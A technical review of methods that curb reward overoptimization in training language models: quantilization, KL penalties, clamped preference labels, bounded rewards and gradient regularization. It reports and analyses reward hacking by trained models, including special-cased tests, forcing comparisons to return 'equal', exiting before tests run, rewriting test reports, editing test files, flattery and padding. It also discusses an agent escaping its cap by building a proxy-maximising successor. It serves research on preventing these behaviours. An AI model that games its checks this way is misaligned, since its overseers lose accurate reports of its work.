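In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues study agents that observe a false reward in a few states. A household robot, for instance, might observe a falsely high reward in the shower. In their simplest case, the agent can reach any state and stay there. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and for every threshold δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have an observed reward of δ or more. The quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward at or above δ, and stays there.

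If a share f of all states give false rewards, they make up at most f / (1 − δ) of the states above the threshold. In the worst case those states are worth nothing and the rest are worth δ, so the average true reward is at least

δ · (1 − f / (1 − δ))

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, where f is the fraction of states that give false rewards. It guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √f)². If f is 0.1%, the agent picks from roughly the top 3% and gets an average true reward of at least about 0.94. An agent that maximises observed reward could get almost no true reward.

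The effect of randomising depends on what the agent randomises over. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a state with a false reward. An agent that randomises its actions nearly always ends up in the bad state, whereas one that picks at random between the two states reaches the good one half the time. Their general version therefore has to choose among policies that earn their reward in different states. They call it impractical because it would have to evaluate every fixed policy.

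A reader in the LessWrong discussion *explained simply quantilizers* similarly worries that a superintelligence might generate thousands of trivial variations on a dangerous action, so that they crowd out everything else in the top fraction. This would work if the quantilizer picked evenly from a list the AI had written, but not if a separate reference model supplies the probabilities. If that model gives a kind of action a total probability of one in a million, dividing it into a thousand variants does not change the total.

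Carey tested quantilization on three simulated games. Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate only the top fraction of human demonstrations, ranked by proxy reward. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network trained to imitate all the demonstrations and with an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the proxy.

| Game | Proxy reward | True reward | What maximising the proxy led to | Demonstrations |
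|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Finishing quickly | Staying on the right-hand hill | 901 |
| Hopper | Leaning forward | Staying up and moving forward | Leaning forward and falling over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the proxy-maximising agent in all three games. On Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation, but those with larger q did about the same as imitation. On the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes quantilization as outperforming the baselines.

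The results also don't follow the theory closely. Only Video Pinball meets the conditions for the guarantee, because the part of the true reward that the proxy omits is never positive there. Yet quantilization did best on Hopper. Small samples may partly explain this, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games. The networks also only approximate the quantilizer, so the exact cap may not apply to them. The experiments are a reasonable test of learning from selected demonstrations but weak evidence about a quantilizer built on a large language model, which can supply as many samples as developers are willing to pay for.

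### Is a KL penalty quantilization by another name?

Some people in AI safety describe a KL penalty as a more elegant form of quantilization, because both optimise a proxy while staying near a trusted distribution. The comparison is partly correct, because quantilization also limits KL divergence. A quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference model, so its KL divergence from that model is at most ln(1/q), or about 4.6 nats when q = 0.01.

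A bound on KL does not imply the quantilizer's bound on harmful behavior. If the reference model does something harmful in one of every million responses, a policy with a KL budget of 4.6 nats can do it in up to 38% of responses, while the quantilizer can do it in at most 0.01%. Even with a budget of 0.15 nats, about 30 times smaller, a policy can do it in about 1.7% of responses, which is 170 times the quantilizer's maximum.

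If all rewards lie within a range of width w, a KL penalty with coefficient β caps the ratio at exp(w / β) at the optimum of the penalised objective. With β = 0.1, as in the earlier example of the one-in-a-million worthless response, this cap is too high to constrain the ratio much. There is no cap if rewards have no upper limit.

Quantilization and KL-penalised fine-tuning become much more alike if developers replace each reward with its percentile. The largest ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability at the KL-penalised optimum is then (1/β) / (1 − exp(−1/β)), which is almost exactly 100 when β = 0.01. Best-of-Poisson, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, draws one response plus a random number of extra ones, with an average of μ extra, and keeps the best. When rewards are percentiles, its largest ratio is μ + 1, and its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the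 lowest possible for the same average reward, which the KL-penalised optimum achieves. The main difference between quantilization and an ordinary KL penalty is therefore that an extreme reward can greatly increase a response's probability under the KL penalty, while a quantilizer ignores how far one response outscores another.

Even with percentiles, the cap on a KL-penalised policy applies only if training reaches the optimum. Best-of-n applies its cap to every response without any training, but it has to generate n responses each time. Developers can avoid generating n responses by training a new model to imitate the choices of best-of-n, but that model may give some responses more probability than the cap allows.

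*MONA* (2025) objects that KL distance has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is, and that developers who can't detect the exploit cannot easily judge how strong the penalty should be. A cap on ratios has the same weakness. It limits how much more likely a harmful output can become, but to choose a safe q, a developer needs to know how often the reference model produces such outputs. Checking a rate of one in a million takes millions of samples and a reliable way to recognise the harm.

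As with a KL penalty, the cap weakens if the reference model moves. If developers train a model on a quantilizer's outputs and then quantilize the new model with the same q of 0.01, an output can become up to 10,000 times as likely as it was under the original model. An agent could escape the cap more directly by building a successor that maximises the proxy. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the reference model would be very unlikely to do it. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. Staying close to the reference model therefore offers little protection against ordinary-looking improvements that happen to remove the cap.

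## Probability clamping of preference labels

Probability clamping limits how confident preference labels can be before developers train a reward model on them. Unlike a KL penalty, PPO clipping and quantilization, which all compare the policy with another model, clamping does not involve the policy. It affects the policy's distance from the reference model only indirectly, through the rewards.

Clamping applies only where rewards come from comparisons. Developers still use such rewards for open-ended tasks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), for example, uses a preference reward model where no program can check the response.

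### Labels from an AI judge

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues clamped preference labels while training assistants at Anthropic to be harmless without human labels for harm. Their feedback process had four steps.

1. A model wrote two responses to a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour.
2. A judge model read both responses and one of 16 written principles, then chose the response that fitted the principle better.
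3. The judge's probabilities for the two choices became the preference label.
4. A reward model learned from 182,831 of these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trained the policy to maximise its score.

When the judge answered immediately, its probabilities matched how often it was right fairly well, and training on them worked much better than training on the same values rounded to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues also had the judge reason step by step before choosing, which makes large models more accurate. But the reasoning usually stated which response was better, so the probability that followed was close to 0 or 1 even when the case for that response was weak.

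Bai and colleagues clamped the probabilities instead of averaging over several samples of reasoning for each pair, which would also have given softer labels. Clamping to a range of 20% to 80% improved results slightly, and 40% to 60% improved them further, so they used the narrower range for their main results. Without clamping, the policies learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues based these findings on their impressions of the responses' quality and variety, and reported no scores for the different ranges.

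The narrower range probably helped by weakening the rewards as well as by correcting the judge's overconfidence. If a judge is right 80% of the time, a calibrated label is 0.8. A label of 0.6 deliberately understates the judge's accuracy, which correcting overconfidence alone would not require.

Policies trained on AI feedback still overoptimised when training went on too long. Some became too harsh, and some added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues report this for their AI-feedback models as a group and don't exempt those trained on clamped labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by many of the same researchers, describes a similar earlier problem with human labels. Early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.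 The researchers blamed too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly solved the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts.

### From a label to a reward gap

Let Δ be the reward of response A minus the reward of response B. The reward model's predicted probability that A is better is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)). If the label is t, the training loss is

−t · ln p − (1 − t) · ln(1 − p)

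The slope of this loss with respect to Δ is p − t. Training therefore widens the gap when p is below t, narrows it when p is above t, and stops when they are equal. That happens at

Δ = ln(t / (1 − t))

The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by exp(Δ/β), where β is the penalty coefficient. Substituting Δ = log(t / (1 − t)) makes this factor (t / (1 − t)) raised to the power 1/β.

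| Label for the preferred response | Reward gap | Odds multiplier, β = 0.1 | Odds multiplier, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 58 | about 10¹⁷⁶ |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | about 1 million | about 10⁶⁰² |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | about 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The last row shows a problem that Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) raise in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If A always beats B in the data, the optimal policy never produces B, whatever the value of β. Even if people prefer A only 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favour A about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that real reward models tend to underfit such labels, which keeps the gap finite and preserves some of the KL penalty's effect. Clamping guarantees a finite target without relying on underfitting.

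### How far clamping equals a stronger KL penalty

The optimal policy depends only on reward divided by β, so dividing every reward gap by some factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor. The reward gap for a label of 0.8 is about 3.4 times the gap for a label of 0.6. Clamping 0.8 to 0.6 at β = 0.1 therefore gives the same odds as keeping the label at 0.8 and raising β to 0.34.

The match is exact only if all the gaps shrink in proportion. A 40% to 60% clamp turns labels of 0.7 and 0.99 into 0.6 and leaves 0.55 unchanged, whereas a stronger KL penalty would preserve their relative strengths. Clamping discards little useful information when the judge's confidence is barely informative, as with the judge that reasoned first, but more when the confidence is accurate.

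Bai and colleagues also clamped only the AI's harmlessness labels. The human helpfulness labels could still produce large reward gaps, so the clamp shifted the balance towards helpfulness. A larger β would have weakened the influence of both sets of labels. Overoptimising for harmlessness had caused the earlier therapy replies, so this shift may explain some of the improvement, but the researchers did not test that.

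Clamping cannot make up for a very small β. Bai and colleagues reused the reinforcement learning settings from the earlier project, where β was only 0.001 and the researchers thought the penalty might be entirely unnecessary. At that value, even a label of 0.6 makes the optimal policy choose A over B almost always. Much of any protection must have come from stopping training long before the optimum.

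Some training algorithms also undo the shrinkage. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so two responses whose rewards differ by 0.41 get the same advantages as two whose rewards differ by 4.1. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that linearly rescaling the reward doesn't change GRPO's advantages. If clamping mainly shrinks the rewards, it has little effect under GRPO.

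### Responses unlike the training pairs

A clamped label limits the reward gap only between two responses that someone compared directly. If A beats B with a label of 0.6 and B beats C with the same label, a reward model that fits both puts A 0.81 above C, twice the gap within either labeled pair.

Extrapolation can produce larger reward gaps. Suppose that in many training pairs one response contains a comforting phrase, the other does not, and the label for the first is 0.6. A reward model can fit these labels by adding 0.41 for each phrase. A response with ten such phrases then scores about 4.1 more than a response with none, even if no training response contained more than one. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the ten-phrase response over the one with none by about 4 × 10¹⁷, compared with 58 for a response with one phrase. A reward model need not extrapolate like this,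 but clamping the labels does not discourage it.

A KL penalty discourages such responses if the reference model rarely produces them, because the penalty keeps the policy close to the reward model's training data, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

An example from the earlier Anthropic project shows how wrong a reward model can be on unfamiliar text. One response to a question was an admission of not knowing the answer. The other was a polished explanation of the US Electoral College that contained subtle mistakes and a claim to have searched Google. The reward models scored the second much higher. Anthropic researchers had written it by hand, whereas all the training responses came from models. Weaker labels might have reduced the difference between the scores, but there is no reason to expect them to reverse it.

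### Clamping the prediction instead of the label

Another version leaves the label at 1 and clamps the reward model's prediction, p, so the loss becomes −ln(clamp(p, 0.4, 0.6)). The two versions train the reward model very differently. The table shows how strongly each one pushes the reward gap, where a positive number means a push to widen the gap in favour of the preferred response.

| Current prediction, p | No clamp | Label clamped to 0.6 | Prediction clamped to 0.4–0.6 |
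|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.80 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| 0.7 | +0.30 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.35 | 0 |

A clamped label always pulls the prediction towards 0.6, from either side. Clamping the prediction instead makes the loss constant outside the range, so a pair whose prediction falls there no longer contributes to training the reward model. If the prediction is 0.95, this only leaves it overconfident. But if it is 0.2, the reward model has the two responses in the wrong order and the pair can't correct it, though updates from other pairs might. PPO avoids the equivalent problem by taking a minimum in its objective.

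In *Reverse Constitutional AI* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), this version improved the coherence of the policy's responses by 15%, as scored by an AI judge.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is an older technique that also weakens labels. It replaces a label of 1 with 1 − ε and a label of 0 with ε. If all the labels are 0 or 1, smoothing with ε = 0.4 is identical to clamping them between 0.4 and 0.6. The two differ for labels in between, because smoothing moves every label towards 0.5 in proportion to its distance from 0.5. For example, smoothing turns labels of 0.7 and 0.9 into 0.54 and 0.58, while clamping turns both into 0.6.

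For a pair in which A is the preferred response, the smoothed loss simplifies to

−ln p + ε · Δ

This is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the reward gap. *GRAM* (2025) similarly describes smoothing as the Bradley-Terry loss plus a regularising term. It calls smoothing critical for training its reward models, but notes that past experience with smoothing in language models was less encouraging.

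In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) found no consistent benefit from label smoothing. They trained reward models on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons and tested each on one familiar dataset and two unfamiliar ones. Smoothing lowered accuracy in four of the six tests, raised it in one and made no difference in the sixth. However, accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Smoothing and clamping mainly change how much higher it scores, so they could help the policy without improving accuracy.

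*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) recommends smoothing the labels of pairs with strong preferences, which reward models tend to overfit. In its PPO runs without a KL penalty, training was steadier when the reward models had learned less from incorrect and ambiguous labels, but the policy's KL divergence from the starting model kept growing.

### Bounded rewards

Developers can also limit the reward itself. The early Anthropic project used the reward model's raw score, though its researchers wrote that they had no good reason to do so. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose using the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative, which leads to the IPO method. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so at β = 0.1 the optimal policy can multiply the reference model's odds between two responses by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The reward also depends on the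 source of the alternatives, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes explicit that this source can be separate from the reference model.

Fu and colleagues apply a similar idea to PPO. Their method, Preference As Reward, subtracts the score of a response from the reference model, r_ref, and passes the difference through the logistic function:

training reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

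By default, they average this over ten reference responses, although a single response worked about as well. The training reward rises fastest when the policy's response and the reference response score the same, and flattens as it approaches 1.

Unlike clamping labels, passing the score through a logistic function limits the reward for every response, including those unlike the training pairs, so heavy-tailed errors can't produce unlimited gains. Suppose a good answer scores 3 points above the reference response and an exploit scores 10 above it. At β = 0.1, using the raw scores multiplies the exploit's odds against the good answer by about 10³⁰. After the logistic function, their rewards are 0.953 and almost 1, and the multiplier is only 1.6. The exploit's reward is still higher, so a small enough β can still make it common. At β = 0.005, which Fu and colleagues used, the multiplier is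 about 13,000.

They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, compare its responses with the starting model's. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, after one pass through the data and at each method's best checkpoint.

| Training reward | After one pass | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
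| Score rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PPO with the bounded reward kept an improvement that ordinary PPO reached and then lost. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the bounded reward did not raise the peak win rate, so stopping ordinary PPO early would have worked about as well for anyone who could measure the win rate. The bounded reward's advantage is that training can continue without that measurement.

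Clipping the score also sets limits, but it failed completely, probably because those limits move. As the policy's scores rise, the running mean rises with them, so the policy can get a higher reward by exploiting the reward model further. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum also has moving limits. It worked for one pass through the data but not for two, while Preference As Reward worked for both.

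In another comparison, raising β to 0.1 gave a similar proxy reward to Preference As Reward but a lower win rate. Shaping the reward can therefore work better than strengthening the KL penalty, but it does not always prevent overoptimization. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a different dataset, the win rate stayed above 60% from step 10,000 to step 30,000, but the policy began to exploit the reward model towards the end of training.

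### Clipping the ratio to the reference model

Researchers also use "clipping" to mean limiting the ratio of a token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, whereas PPO clips the ratio to the last policy. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) offers clipping against the reference model as an option. Its method subtracts a KL term from each response's reward, then compares the results for several responses to the same prompt. The KL term is β times the sum, over all tokens, of ln(policy probability / reference probability). The optional clipping keeps each logarithm between −0.05 and 0.05, which corresponds to ratios from about 0.95 to 1.05.

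The policy's actual ratios can still leave that range, because the clipped values only determine how much weight each response gets in an update. The update can still change the probability of a token whose ratio is outside the range. Clipping also weakens the penalty for large changes. If a token becomes 1,000 times as likely as under the reference model, the ordinary KL term subtracts 6.9β from the response's reward, but the clipped one subtracts only 0.05β. In a single training run, clipping gave higher rewards early and a smaller advantage later. Zhang and Zhang note that this does not establish better accuracy on new problems.

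Clipping the weights of samples from a fixed reference model can limit the target policy's ratios. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) considers training on such samples, with each response weighted by the ratio of its ideal probability to its reference probability. Capping the largest weights makes training more stable, but it changes the policy that training aims for if any weight exceeds the cap. The new target limits how much more likely any response can become than under the reference model, much as a quantilizer does, although a trained network may not match the target exactly.

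## Exploits the reference model already knows

An automatic check usually gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so it cannot produce the unlimited, heavy-tailed reward errors that defeat a KL penalty. But a wrong answer that passes gets the same reward as a right one. If the reference model already produces such answers now and then, staying close to it offers little protection against them.

### Rewards from automatic checks

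In programming, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a stored solution. When a program can't check the response, developers use another language model to grade it, often giving the grader the correct answer. Researchers call training with rewards based on tests and stored answers "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

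All of these checks can pass bad work. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) collects published examples: test suites that accepted programs which worked only on the visible tests, answer checks that rewarded invalid reasoning, and AI judges that accepted stray symbols or a generic opening line as answers.

### Why developers dropped the penalty

The DAPO project removed the KL penalty in 2025 to improve performance, according to Liu and colleagues, and many open recipes followed. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 dropped the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". His own team tried a small penalty on TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe left it out. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trains a coding model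 for thousands of steps with no penalty and no reference model.

Lambert adds that for agents, the more urgent problem is drift from the version of the model that generated the training data, which clipping and similar rules address. Removing the penalty also doesn't necessarily move the policy far from the reference model. In a public run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with no penalty (β = 0), the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated.

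Others dropped the penalty, but ProRL kept it by resetting the reference model. Accounts differ on whether Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 kept it. Ackermann and colleagues list K2 among the models that kept the penalty for stability, while Lambert says the recipes from K2 to K3 had none.

The reasons given are mostly about speed and reward. If the check that supplies the reward accepts exploits, neither measure shows whether they are spreading.

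### When an exploit takes over

Suppose the reference model uses an exploit once in 1,000 responses, and the exploit scores 1 point more than any other response. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(1/β).

1. Under the reference model, the odds are 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.001.
2. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is e², about 7.4. The new odds are 0.0074, so the exploit makes up 0.7% of outputs.
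3. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000. The new odds are 22 to 1, so the exploit makes up about 96% of outputs.

In general, if ρ is the exploit's reference probability and Δ is its reward advantage, its share at the optimum is

ρ · exp(Δ/β) / (1 − ρ + ρ · exp(Δ/β))

This reaches one half when ρ / (1 − ρ) equals exp(−Δ/β). For a rare exploit, 1 − ρ is close to 1, so the policy produces the exploit more than half the time once its reference probability exceeds roughly exp(−Δ/β). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, derives the same relationship for any two outputs. If the reference model gives both the same probability, the policy is more likely to produce the one with the higher proxy reward.

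| β | Final share of an exploit that starts at 0.1% | Starting rate needed to reach half of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 1 in 485 million |

The exploit's share of responses rises abruptly as β falls. It reaches 13% when a developer lowers β from 0.5 to 0.2, and at 0.1 the policy uses the exploit almost every time. The KL divergence would not reveal the problem, because a policy that always uses this exploit is 6.9 nats from the reference model, well within the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed GPT-2.

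Solving the rule for β shows that the exploit stays below half of outputs if β is above roughly Δ / ln(1/ρ), which is 0.145 here. With a fixed reference model, a β above that value prevents a takeover however long training lasts, while a lower β only delays it. Because of the logarithm, making the exploit 1,000 times rarer in the reference model only halves the required β, to about 0.07. Halving the exploit's reward advantage has the same effect.

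Nobody knows ρ or Δ for an exploit they have not found. The same formula also applies to improvements. A correct method that the reference model finds once in 1,000 attempts, and that scores 1 point more than the usual output, becomes the normal response only if β is below 0.145. Any β high enough to suppress the exploit would suppress the correct method too. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for penalty strengths that suppressed exploits without suppressing real improvement in small simulated environments. Often no such strength existed for either a KL or a chi-squared penalty.

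### Flattery, length and special-cased tests

Flattery is common in ordinary text, so a small reward advantage can make it frequent in the policy's replies. Suppose the reference model opens 5% of its replies with undeserved praise, and the reward model scores those replies 0.3 points higher. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy opens 51% of its replies with such praise, and with β = 0.05, 95%. A policy that always flatters has a KL divergence of just 3 nats from the reference model.

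Length behaves differently because it varies continuously. Suppose the reference model's replies average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, in a normal distribution, and every 100 extra words add 0.1 points. Multiplying by exp(reward / β) then moves the whole distribution up by

(standard deviation)² × (reward per word) / β

The average reply length grows steadily as the penalty weakens, with no point at which the exploit suddenly takes over. It rises by 25 words at β = 0.1 and by 250 words at β = 0.01. At β = 0.01, the typical reply is longer than all but one in 3.5 million of the reference model's replies.

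Special-casing means writing a program that recognises particular test inputs and returns the expected outputs, instead of solving the problem. *X-Coder* (2026) examines 700 programs written by its model after reinforcement learning. Sixty contained an exploit, and 56 of those had sample inputs and outputs written into the code. All but one of the sixty failed every hidden test.

*X-Coder* rewards the fraction of tests passed, so a special-cased program can earn partial credit. Suppose such a program passes a fifth of the training tests on a problem where honest attempts pass none. Its reward is then 0.2 higher than theirs, and if it starts as one in 1,000 outputs, it grows to 96% of them at β = 0.02. On a problem that honest attempts usually solve, the special-cased program scores worse than they do and becomes rarer. This kind of exploit should therefore concentrate on problems that are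 too hard for the model.

### When right and wrong answers earn the same reward

A pass-or-fail check gives an exploit the same reward as a correct answer, and a higher reward than a failed one. The optimal policy therefore multiplies the probabilities of the exploit and the correct answer by the same factor. As Li and colleagues point out, the exploit's share of the passing answers to a given problem stays the same as in the reference model, for every β.

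Whether this is reassuring depends on the problem. If the reference model solves a problem half the time and exploits the check once in 1,000 attempts, exploits make up 0.2% of passing answers before and after training. If it solves the problem only once in 10,000 attempts and exploits the check at the same rate, exploits make up 91% of passing answers. As β falls, almost all of the policy's answers pass, so in the second case about 91% of its answers are exploits.

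Actual training departs from this optimum because a network uses the same parameters for every problem. A wrong answer that the checker accepts on one problem may fail on the others, and each failure makes that answer less likely on every problem. Li and colleagues studied this in a setting small enough for them to calculate every probability. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters learned 64 single-digit multiplications, and for each one the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the answers that passed were wrong.

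When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training reduced that share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64 problems, nothing pushed the share down. With a cautious learning rate, it ended at 16% on average, though the ten runs varied too much to call this a rise. With a learning rate three times as high, it rose in every run, by 60 percentage points on average.

A KL penalty pulled the results back towards the reference model. In the one-problem case, raising β to 0.3 preserved wrong answers that training would otherwise have removed, which lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. By the same reasoning, a penalty should help when training would amplify an exploit that works everywhere. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only if the reference model's mixture of right and wrong answers is better than the one training would reach. Their model is tiny, and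 they planted its errors in its earlier training data, so the percentages won't carry over to large models.

### Experiments on gameable coding tasks

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, varied the penalty on much larger models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They were trying to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to exploit the company's own training environments then misbehaved in unrelated tests. They used difficult competition problems and left three ways to cheat. A program could make every comparison return "equal", exit before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report to read "passed".

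They trained two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, ranging from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. The prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. At β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02, all four models learned to cheat in most runs, and they learned sooner when β was smaller. In one run, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to cheat and later stopped.

The takeover rule may explain why penalties of this size did so little. Passing the tests was worth 4 points. At β = 0.02, an advantage of 4 gives a threshold of e⁻²⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁸⁷, and even β = 0.1, which they tried on one model, gives about one in 10¹⁷. The training algorithm rescales rewards, so these figures are rough, but a model that has just read a description of the exploit will produce it far more often than either threshold. The penalty could delay cheating here but was unlikely to do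 more.

In other runs, the researchers removed the descriptions from the prompt and first taught the models about the exploits by fine-tuning them on about 70,000 invented documents. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned models cheated very rarely without a hint, while the original models never did. With no KL penalty, both Olmo models then learned to cheat reliably, but both GPT-OSS models did not. When the researchers combined the documents with the descriptions in the prompt, all four learned to cheat. A model that knows about an exploit may therefore still not learn to use it, because it also has to try the exploit often enough during training for the reward to reinforce it.

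In *Preliminary investigation* (2026), a follow-up with three runs per setting, Golechha, Black and Bloom found that a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model cheated with or without the penalty, but its written reasoning mentioned the cheating less often with the penalty. They say the Anthropic study does not describe this unexpected side effect.

Two papers use a simpler task based on the number game Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the model can edit both its solution and the file that tests it. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model discovered exploits through reinforcement learning alone, often by changing the target to a number it could reach. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated only after supervised fine-tuning on data that included exploits, but it then cheated in up to about 96% of attempts, always by making the test function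 return "true". The fine-tuning had taught it a specific exploit as well as a willingness to cheat.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with KL penalties of several strengths. On the Countdown programming task, the policy cheated more than 96% of the time at every strength. The paper's explanation is that a cheating program can reuse most of the tokens and patterns of an honest one, so its KL divergence stays low. Stronger penalties often reduced correctness considerably. The paper's own method, which combines automatic checks with human demonstrations, reduced cheating to 1%, so the exploit was avoidable on this task.

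### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues' gradient regularization subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the training objective. The gradient's length measures how steeply the average proxy reward changes with the network's parameters.

1. Calculate the gradient on a batch of responses.
2. Move the parameters a tiny distance along it and calculate the gradient again on the same responses.
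3. Use the difference between the two to steer the update towards regions where the reward is flatter.

The argument for this is that similar responses should have similar true rewards. If the proxy scores two nearly identical responses very differently, it must be wrong about at least one of them, so a policy on a sharp peak in the proxy reward is probably exploiting an error. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise. Text generation has neither, so the case for language models depends on the experiments.

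The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For the first two rows, a program compared answers with the stored solutions, and for the last two, a 1.5-billion-parameter model graded them.

| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Stored answer, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
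| AI judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty barely hurt the larger model when its answers were graded against a stored answer, and it helped the smaller model only a little when an AI judge did the grading. Gradient regularization did best in every case. The comparison somewhat favours it, because the researchers tried two learning rates for gradient regularization but used an untuned β of 0.05 for the KL penalty. They also ran the larger model only once per setting.

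Even the stored-answer reward gave easy points for formatting. Correct formatting earned up to 3 points, and a correct answer up to 2. Without regularization, the 0.5-billion-parameter model focused on formatting, and its accuracy suffered. With gradient regularization, it formatted its answers slightly worse but got more of them right.

The researchers did not test the method on gameable unit tests, which might be harder for it. A program that exits before the tests run passes no matter what the rest of its code does, so its reward could form the kind of broad plateau that gradient regularization favours.

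### Does a stricter start make later training worse?

Developers often train a model on preference data and then continue with reinforcement learning. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that staying closer to the reference model in the first stage leads to more exploitation in the second. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at β = 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then trained each version on mathematics problems, using rewards from three small reward models, and tracked its accuracy. Their measure of damage rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as β increased.

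This is weak evidence. The paper reports one result for each of three values of β, and three results in random order would rise steadily one time in six. The penalty in the second stage also grew with β, so the runs differed in more than their starting points.

The measure of damage is also a problem. It divides the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and adds up only the positive differences. Most of the differences were negative because accuracy had improved more than the proxy reward. One was −3 million, probably because the measured starting accuracy was zero and the formula divided by a tiny constant instead.

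The measurements don't support the proposed explanation either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a large β narrows the model's range of responses and moves those responses away from the reward models' training data. But the three DPO models had almost the same entropy, and responses from the model with the largest β were slightly closer to that data. The proof in the paper's appendix shows entropy rising with β, which is the opposite of the proposition it is meant to prove.

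A weaker version of the worry is still reasonable, because the second stage uses the DPO model as its reference. As after a reference reset, the penalty makes it harder to train away any exploit that this model has already learned.

### If the checker is correct

A stronger argument for dropping the penalty builds on Lambert's point that automatic checks are less prone to overoptimization. It holds that a correct checker leaves little to exploit, so staying close to the reference model only reduces capability. The stored-answer results fit this argument, although the loss was close to zero for the larger model and tuning β might have reduced it for the smaller one.

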